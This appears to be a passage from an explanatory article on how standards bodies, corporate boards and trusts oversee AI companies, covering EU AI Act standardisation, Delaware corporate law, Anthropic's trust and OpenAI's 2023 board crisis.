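# Standards Bodies, Corporate Boards and Trusts as Overseers of Powerful AI

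## What are standards bodies, corporate boards and trusts, and what are they asked to oversee?

Standards bodies, corporate boards and trusts are private institutions that can oversee the companies building powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Participants in a standards body agree on written technical or management rules that many firms can follow. A board of directors holds final authority over one corporation and appoints its chief executive. A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for somebody else's benefit or for a stated purpose. It becomes an overseer of AI when that property includes voting shares in an AI company.

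All three kinds of overseer already exist. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors.

### The decisions at stake

Five decisions by a company developing powerful AI matter most to people outside it: whether to commit the data and computing power to train a more capable model, whether to let its own staff use the model, whether to release it to customers, whether to stop a training run or withdraw a model already in use, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Release draws most of the attention because it is public, but a model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments can do harm without being released.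 An overseer whose powers begin at release therefore has no control over the decisions to train a model and use it internally.

By default, managers make these choices and directors supervise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, involves directors more directly in one situation. It calls for approval from both the board and the trust when the company goes ahead partly because its model would add little to existing risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

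Public law has also begun to influence these choices. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Under both, the company still makes the ordinary decision to release a model.

### How directors answer to shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law is the starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) provides otherwise. Shareholders do not run the companies they own, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a dispute in which stockholders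 tried to remove a chief executive by written consent. The court held the consent ineffective because only the board can hire and fire officers. Similarly, an investor who thinks an AI model should not be released can try to change the directors but cannot overrule the decision to release it.

Shareholders' power therefore lies mostly in changing the directors. They elect them, and large American companies have mostly moved this century to electing the whole board every year, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The Delaware Code has two exceptions that matter for AI companies. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause to remove one early. And if the charter gives a class of shares the right to elect a director,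 only holders of that class can remove that director without cause.

Shareholders can also sue. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care to the people or purpose they serve. In an ordinary corporation, that means the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce both leniently. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that a presumption called the business judgment rule protects any decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors usually breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and even then a charter may excuse them from paying damages.

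Shareholders would be unlikely to win a lawsuit against a board that read the test results, had no conflict of interest and approved a disastrous release in good faith. They would have a stronger case if the board had knowingly broken a statute, because the duty of loyalty bars directors from causing the company to violate the law for profit. That duty also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether managers comply with the law. Any public rule on AI safety therefore becomes part of the directors' duty to their company.

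Anthropic adds in the announcement of its trust that directors often receive shares as pay, and concludes that all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. This is a fair description of the textbook company, but it fits founder-led technology firms less well, because many of them sell the public shares with few or no votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

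Anthropic has also been publicly traded since 19 November 2026, and it finished its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). But a single share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The co-founders' company can also vote that share on every director whom the trust does not pick, so those directors are in practice accountable to the founders. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice", which is close to the filing's own wording.

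### The argument from externalities

Anthropic's case for altering its own governance starts from externalities. An externality is a harm or benefit that a transaction causes to someone who took no part in it and did not agree to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can hold out for prices and terms that reflect their costs. The general public has no contract with the company, and it has no vote either, since only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. The board therefore takes harm to the public into account only if a law makes it do so or the directors happen to care. This default serves the public worse as the harm outside the company's contracts grows, and Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large. In its prospectus, the Los Angeles Times reported, Anthropic warned investors that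 advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society.

Limited liability makes the mismatch worse. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, while losses to everyone else have no such limit. A project with an enormous payoff and a small chance of catastrophe can therefore be a good bet for shareholders even if it is terrible for the public.

The reasoning is sound, though Anthropic plainly benefits if people accept it. Anthropic maintains that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, so the argument matters only for rare and extreme choices, such as whether to evaluate a model for catastrophic risks or get to market first. It also doesn't establish that the remedy should be private. Pollution, for example, is usually addressed through laws, taxes or liability in court. Anthropic looked elsewhere because the technology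 had advanced faster than the kinds of laws and norms that constrain other hazardous industries. That reason is somewhat weaker now that California and the EU have rules for frontier developers, but it still applies.

Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler, writing for Warwick Business School in 2023, went further and argued that share ownership itself is the source of bias. They recommend the company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders. (Tate runs NAG, whose software belongs to one such company.) The drawback is that a company without shares cannot raise money by selling them, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion that way in its listing.

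### Changing what directors weigh, and who they are

Anthropic's and OpenAI's operating companies have shareholders and are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. PBC status broadens what directors may consider, but does much less to hold them accountable for doing so. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to a member of the public on account of that person's stake in the public benefit. They satisfy their duty to stockholders if their decision on how to balance these interests is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

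Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of about $97, $2 million is roughly 20,600 shares, which many funds could buy. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders would need the full 2%. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, put the company's value at over $500 billion in early 2026, which would make a 2% stake worth more than $10 billion.

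A Delaware court ruled on PBC directors' duties for the first time on 29 July 2026. Investors in a private PBC had taken convertible debt that would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the committee that negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims, in part because the plaintiffs had complained about stockholders' financial interests and had not challenged the committee's overall balancing of interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have wide protection. They are hardly neutral about the form, since their law firm helped design Anthropic's trust. But Ebrahim, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, takes much the same view that the law lets the board decide how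 to weigh the interests and what to report about them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI's directors face a tighter rule on safety and security, where the company's agreements with two state attorneys general allow them to consider only its mission.

A trust, by contrast, influences the choice of directors. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust exists to achieve a purpose instead of to benefit named people, so nobody has an obvious right to go to court, and the trust's terms have to give someone that right. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as Anthropic's outside counsel on the design of its trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.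 They do not list members of the public among those who can enforce it.

The trust's power over the company comes from a special class of stock, whose rights the company's charter defines. Delaware law lets a charter give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, however little money its holders have invested. Anthropic's Class T stock gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board, but no vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Ordinary stockholders cannot remove a Class T director without cause, however many of them want to.

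### Making rules and making decisions

Suppose tests show that a new model can help an amateur break into computer networks. A standards body may have written a standard for how a company should run such tests, what records it should keep and which risks it should address before release. It will have written that standard months or years earlier, for every firm that adopts it. The body's members may never learn that this model exists, and they make no decisions inside the company.

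The board can order more safeguards, delay the release or cancel it, and it can fire a chief executive who refuses. But its authority covers only its own company, and a competitor may release a similar model the same week. The trust has chosen some of the board's members and can replace them if it dislikes what they do, but it doesn't write the test or decide whether to release the model.

In practice these roles overlap a little. A PBC's charter may require the company to use a third-party standard when it reports on its public purpose. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its trust request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, a power that goes beyond picking directors. Neither arrangement lets a standards body make decisions for a company, and a standard has no effect on a company that ignores it unless a law or contract gives it force.

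### Four tests

Institutions this different need common questions, and preferably ones that a reader could settle from a charter, a statute or a public record.

*What is published?* This question tests transparency, meaning how much outsiders can learn about who decides, on what evidence and with what result. General assurances of openness are weak evidence of it. Delaware, for example, requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. Wider publication depends on the charter or some other obligation.

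Contestability means that someone affected by a decision can challenge it and require the decision-maker to answer or reconsider. A public comment form does not provide this if the people who receive the comments are free to ignore them.

An oversight body is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it oversees, or of another narrow group. Because motives are hard to prove, it is more practical to ask whose agreement is enough to change the outcome, which can be checked by counting votes. If four of Anthropic's seven co-founders agree, they control how the founders' share is voted, and therefore the election of every director outside the trust's majority. Counting votes misses some influence, so a full answer also has to include whoever supplies the money. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, yet Tate and Stadler credit its intervention with reversing the board's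 dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman.

A rule or promise is enforceable if someone with legal standing can impose a remedy or penalty when it is broken. A board can dismiss an executive, and a large enough shareholder can ask a court to examine how a public benefit corporation balanced shareholders' interests against the public's. People injured by an AI product may sue over the injury, as plaintiffs in several cases against OpenAI have done, but they cannot sue the directors for giving the public's interests too little weight unless they also own enough shares.

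## How does a standards body make a rule for AI?

A standards body influences companies only through the text it writes, so it matters who may draft that text, whose objection can delay it, and how long the process takes.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have had a joint committee, JTC 21, since June 2021. Both committees take a standard through roughly the same stages.

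### From proposal to publication

A standard starts when a member proposes it and enough other members vote to take it on. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that ISO and IEC respond to needs their members raise and do not set their own agenda. In Europe, the Commission can also request a standard to support a law.

A working group of experts then writes a draft and circulates it inside the committee. Members send back comments, often with replacement wording for a particular clause, and the group meets to accept, amend or reject each one. The drafts stay confidential at this stage. The EU's ombudswoman has called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

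The draft then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies publish it, accept comments from anyone in their country, and vote on the text. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a final yes-or-no ballot, which CEN and CENELEC call the Formal Vote.

The finished standard goes on sale. ISO and IEC depend partly on income from sales, so most of their standards are behind a paywall. A European standard becomes a national standard, word for word, in each of CEN's 34 member countries.

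Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. In late 2025, SC 42 was already planning to amend two of its 2022 standards, one on AI terminology and one on machine-learning systems, to add concepts for AI agents. The plan appears in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation.

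### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies decide by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. ISO/IEC Guide 2, which defines standards terms, describes consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group of stakeholders on a substantial issue. The process must also try to take account of all parties' views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Someone, normally the committee's chair, has to judge whether an objector represents an important interest and whether the objection is substantial. Voting provides a check. At ISO, a draft passes the enquiry stage if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, so it can pass even if a few countries oppose it.

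People reach consensus more easily on measurements than on values. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts, with fairness in large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) as the test case. Committee members have to present their disagreements as technical ones, and many interviewees doubted that this could work for fairness. One existing ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. That may be a sensible way to agree on a text, but it leaves out most of what people were arguing about.

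### Four kinds of body

SC 42 and JTC 21 are made up of national delegations, each representing its country. Experts apply to join through a national standards body. SC 42 has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in ballots on European standards. Company employees do much of the work in both systems, and a multinational can place experts in several national committees at once.

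The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical protocols, has no delegations or formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves. Groups work by "rough consensus". The chair considers whether the group has properly answered each technical objection, even if the objector is still unhappy, and does not count votes. One person with a good unanswered objection can hold up a text that a hundred others support.

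Industry consortia are even faster, because the companies that write a specification are often the ones that will use it. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation to look after shared tools for AI agents. These include the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to outside data and software. Companies pay to be members and the largest contributors sit on the foundation's governing board, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

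Government institutes can publish guidance without a committee's agreement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does so after consulting widely, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models and works with developers on voluntary standards. NIST has also experimented with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with outside contributors and passes to standards bodies to speed up their work. An institute like this can move quickly, but it answers to the government of the day, which can change its priorities.

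The choice between these bodies depends on what a standard is for. Roberts and Ziosi recall that ISO tried to write standards for the internet and had little success against newer organisations such as the IETF. But internet companies needed common protocols because their products would not work together without them. The Model Context Protocol meets a similar need. A safety standard mostly protects people outside the developer's company, so the developer can ignore it and still have a working product. Without a law, a demanding customer or a threat to its reputation, the developer has much less reason to help write a strict standard.

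Broad membership also has drawbacks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares possible groupings for writing standards on the most capable models. It rates a small group of like-minded governments high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives a group as inclusive as SC 42 the opposite ratings.

### What the EU asked for

JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's term for systems whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that screens job applicants or helps the police. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards:

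- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency to users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the law

The European Commission's request refers to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but in its reply to an inquiry by the Ombudsman, the Commission listed Articles 10 to 15, 17 (quality management) and 43 (conformity assessment). The omission of Article 9, on risk management, looks like a slip, because risk management comes first among the ten areas and JTC 21 has drafted a standard for it.

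The request does not cover the general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic build, except where somebody turns one into a high-risk system. Developers of those models can follow the EU's code of practice, but doing so does not give them the presumption of conformity, under which a firm that follows an officially cited harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company could train a more capable model and use it in its own research without any of JTC 21's standards applying.

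### EN 18286, from request to Official Journal

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to get through. The Commission made its original request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025. These dates come from the committee secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter post on the delay, gives August 2025 as the due date. JTC 21 missed both dates. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission replaced its request with a new one that set a deadline of August 2026.

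The secretariat blamed the technical complexity of the work, the time it takes to build consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before. Roberts and Ziosi heard a similar account of AI standards generally, in which newcomers reopened questions that a group had almost settled. One interviewee thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The committee also started work before the law had its final wording, which can't have helped.

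In June 2025 the committee held an internal ballot on the draft, which drew many comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The working group unanimously agreed on a text on 14 October. The public enquiry opened on 30 October, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026.

Sources give different dates for the standard's adoption because they describe different steps. The final ballot closed on 11 June 2026, so CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) puts approval in June. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records formal adoption on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

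A European standard gains its special legal effect only after the Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox confirms the citation in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) and says that providers who implement the standard will be presumed to conform with Article 17. The process took 41 months from first request to citation.

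The lack of standards helped to change the EU's AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists missing harmonised standards among the problems behind the Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case they never came. Legislators chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). The standalone rules had been due on 2 August 2026, so the lateness of JTC 21, a private committee, contributed to a 16-month delay in a public law without any of its members having to oppose that law.

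### The vote that drafts may skip

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards that supervise CEN's and CENELEC's work agreed to two exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for final comments. They also allowed a draft to be published without the Formal Vote if the public enquiry vote was positive.

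Normally the working group considers comments from the enquiry before the final ballot. Under the second measure, when a draft skips that ballot, the comments wait for the next version, which JTC 21 will start preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A national body that likes a draft but has found a serious mistake in it can then either vote yes and hope for a prompt revision, or vote no and perhaps hold up the whole standard.

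The boards defended the package as temporary and pointed out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. The law firm CMS reports in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several members of JTC 21 objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would undermine consensus. According to the ETUC newsletter, the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take the concerns into account.

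EN 18286 went through a Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the experts reviewed all the comments and then sent the text to the vote. CEN's catalogue record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the vote closed on 11 June, and Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, also says the standard passed a formal vote. The standard could be mistaken for one that skipped the vote, because its enquiry opened two weeks after the boards' decision and the announcement of that decision mentions it.

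The scope clause in the enquiry draft covered organisations that provide AI systems, without mentioning high-risk ones. The later catalogue description adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. If a comment at the enquiry prompted this change, the shortcut would have postponed it to the second edition.

### Managing a process and meeting a threshold

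EN 18286 is a process standard, also called a management standard, which means it sets out how a company should organise itself. The headings in the enquiry draft include quality policy, staff competence, validation, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. None of the headings refers to a score that an AI system must reach. A performance standard sets a required result, such as the impact a bicycle helmet must withstand or the share of requests for help with a cyberattack that an AI model must refuse.

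The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can audit and certify the organisation, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies. Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic among the companies using ISO/IEC 42001, but they found low adoption of most international AI standards.

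An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes little about a model, because the standard sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose two companies test whether their models can help an amateur break into a computer network. One has decided not to release a model that succeeds in more than 1% of attempts, and the other has set its limit at 40%. Each writes down its limit, puts a manager in charge and records the results. If both models succeed 30% of the time, the first company holds its model back and the second releases it. An auditor could certify both companies without testing either model.

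The certificate is still useful as evidence that somebody had the job of assessing the risk and that the company kept records, which a board or a court might later want to read. But it isn't evidence that the company made a good decision.

Certifying the model itself would be more direct, but models change constantly. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate could lose its value shortly after it was issued, and suggested that certifying the organisation might be better. That certificate would last longer but provide less information about the product.

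ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the EU's requirement for a management process either. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, EN 18286. EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so a company cannot choose its own aims instead. An annex matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 so that firms can build on what they already have. Even so, following EN 18286 gives a company the presumption of conformity only for the Article 17 requirements that the standard covers. Other standards cover the accuracy of its hiring software.

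Thresholds are harder to agree on because people need to settle both how to measure something and how much of it to accept. One example is the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The rule is simple and measurable, but one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following it would be illegal to deploy in Britain, which has different equality law. An international committee could standardise the calculation much more easily than the 80% threshold.

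Even the measurement of dangerous capabilities is unsettled. In November 2025 SC 42 was still developing a specification on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Such a standard can make two companies' results comparable, but somebody still has to decide which results should stop a release.

### Should standards bodies leave the frontier alone?

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should focus on well-established ("trailing-edge") problems and write fairly general standards on process and management. They would leave "leading-edge" technical detail to consortia and government AI institutes, which can update it faster. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model before release, while a consortium such as MLCommons supplied the benchmark. The standards body would work with these groups instead of competing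 with them.

Their main reason is speed. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, and a detailed test for the most capable models could be obsolete before the final vote. EN 18286 partly supports this argument. If JTC 21 had spent those 41 months on a test of hacking ability, it would have designed the test with 2023's models in mind. But the work was slow even though quality management is a long-settled subject. ISO has had a general standard for it, ISO 9001, since 1987, and EN 18286 has an annex showing how the two correspond. The work still took time because the committee had to fit quality management to a new law.

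ISO and IEC can already speed up their work by letting outside organisations submit a finished specification for approval, or by using a fast-track procedure. Roberts and Ziosi argue that these routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own way.

The European experience suggests that the shortcut also comes too late in the process. EN 18286 took 29 of its 41 months to reach the public enquiry. Less than five months passed between the end of the enquiry and the close of the Formal Vote, and the experts needed part of that time to work through the comments. Skipping the vote would therefore have saved a few months at most. The small drafting group is meant to speed up the longer, earlier phase, but participants do most of their arguing and persuading during that phase.

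Results by the summer of 2026 were modest. The boards wanted the key standards available by the last quarter of the year. In July, according to Danish Standards, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were at public enquiry, while those on bias and data quality were with the Commission and would probably go to enquiry in September. If those two enquiries took twelve weeks, as EN 18286's did, they would finish in December, leaving very little time to publish before the new year, even without a final vote. The package may well have helped, since all these drafts were progressing, but standards are still made far more slowly than companies release models.

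Roberts and Ziosi are probably right about detailed tests, but their evidence has limits. They studied fairness, and they say the case was not meant to represent every area. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because people disagree about what it is. But almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and the difficulty there is mostly measurement. Their division of labour may suit that kind of risk better, because a technical institute could improve the test without reopening an argument about values.

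Bringing benchmarks from more agile groups such as MLCommons into formal standards would require stronger links than exist now. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that relations with the government institutes appeared weak. According to interviewees, several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from traditional standard-making and focused on the agile groups instead. The European Commission also assesses a particular text before it cites a standard, so a benchmark that changed every few months could hardly share in the legal presumption of conformity unless someone kept checking the new versions.

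The division of labour also leaves open who should decide whether the limit in the hacking example is 1% or 40%. A consortium could update the figure quickly, but its members would be deciding how much risk they may impose on other people. A committee of national delegations would have a better claim to decide, but it might take three years.

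## How does a board oversee an AI company, and what does OpenAI's record show?

A company's board can decide how much risk is too much, a question that standards committees tend to leave open. If tests show that a new model breaks into computer networks in 30% of attempts, the directors can decide that this is too often and cancel the release the same day, without approval from anyone outside the company. But this depends on the directors hearing about the test and the people who run the company going along with the decision, and OpenAI's directors have had trouble with both.

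### What directors can do

A board's bluntest power is to dismiss the chief executive. Directors can do this at any time and without giving a reason, though the company may then owe compensation. Dismissal is a clumsy way to win an argument about one model, because it makes the leadership of the whole company uncertain.

Delaware law also requires a board vote before a corporation merges, issues shares or amends its charter, but not before it trains or releases an AI model. Directors review those decisions only if the company's rules require it or a director asks to. A board that wants a regular say over releases has to write that role into a charter, a policy or a committee's mandate.

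A committee lets a few directors study a subject more closely than the full board can. Delaware lets boards delegate most of their powers to committees, so a safety committee can make decisions as well as offer advice. Safety committees are less common than the audit committees that check a company's accounts. Boeing's board created one for aircraft safety only in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court let a shareholder lawsuit against the directors over those crashes proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it.

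Directors can demand information too. A Delaware director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, which is a broader right than a shareholder has. Directors can also slow a review by asking questions, since it cannot finish until they are answered.

### Part-time directors and second-hand facts

Most directors have other jobs. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, runs the AI company Sierra. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Vince also became chair of the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. People with these commitments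 have time to read papers and question managers, but not to watch a training run.

Directors depend on managers for the facts. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. Without that protection, few sensible people would join a board. But a director who receives a misleading report may do everything the law requires and still approve the wrong thing.

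Several people who worked with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have testified to problems of this kind. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not think he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). An outside director who heard the same claim in a summary probably could not have checked it as Murati could from inside the company.

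This testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. When questioned about his honesty, Altman mostly asked Musk's lawyer to point to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations.

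### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI outright. Investors had invested in a subsidiary that capped their profits. They had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors. Even Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, had no seat on the board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

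Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence against Altman, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). His memo to the board accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. McCauley had begun to doubt whether she could trust Altman after a series of smaller interactions, according to Courthouse News. She also said she increasingly doubted that the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the company.

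On Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman. In a public statement, they said they had done so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley and her colleagues soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

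Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision, and Altman returned to the office to negotiate. Murati had complaints about Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pushed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Late on Sunday the directors declined to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

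Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal. Altman came back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board.

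### Why a legally valid decision did not hold

The directors reversed the dismissal because they were about to lose nearly all of the company's employees. No court had struck it down, and no shareholder had the votes to overturn it.

The employees had leverage because they could leave. Most of the 700 who threatened to resign needed a salary, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat believable. They also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company staying intact. Those investors couldn't vote against the directors, but they could refuse to fund what remained of the company.

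Microsoft had the most leverage because it supplied OpenAI's computing power, held a licence to much of its technology and could hire its staff. That gave it most of what it needed to rebuild OpenAI in-house. The board had the power to remove Altman, but it could not stop OpenAI's researchers from leaving to work with him.

The directors made their position worse by offering the public one sentence of explanation, giving their most important partner almost no warning and appointing an interim chief executive who didn't support their decision. A better-prepared board might have lasted longer. But the examples of Murati and Sutskever suggest that fuller disclosure may not have saved the decision. Both knew a good deal of the case against Altman, and Sutskever had assembled much of it, yet both ended up wanting him back because the company seemed likely to collapse otherwise.

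The episode tested only the board's power to dismiss. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the decision arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Holding back one model for a month threatens much less, because nobody loses a job, the shares keep most of their value, and the staff have little reason to revolt. This is a reason to give directors a narrower power that they can use repeatedly, and OpenAI's nonprofit now has something close to that.

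### The OpenAI Foundation's two holdings

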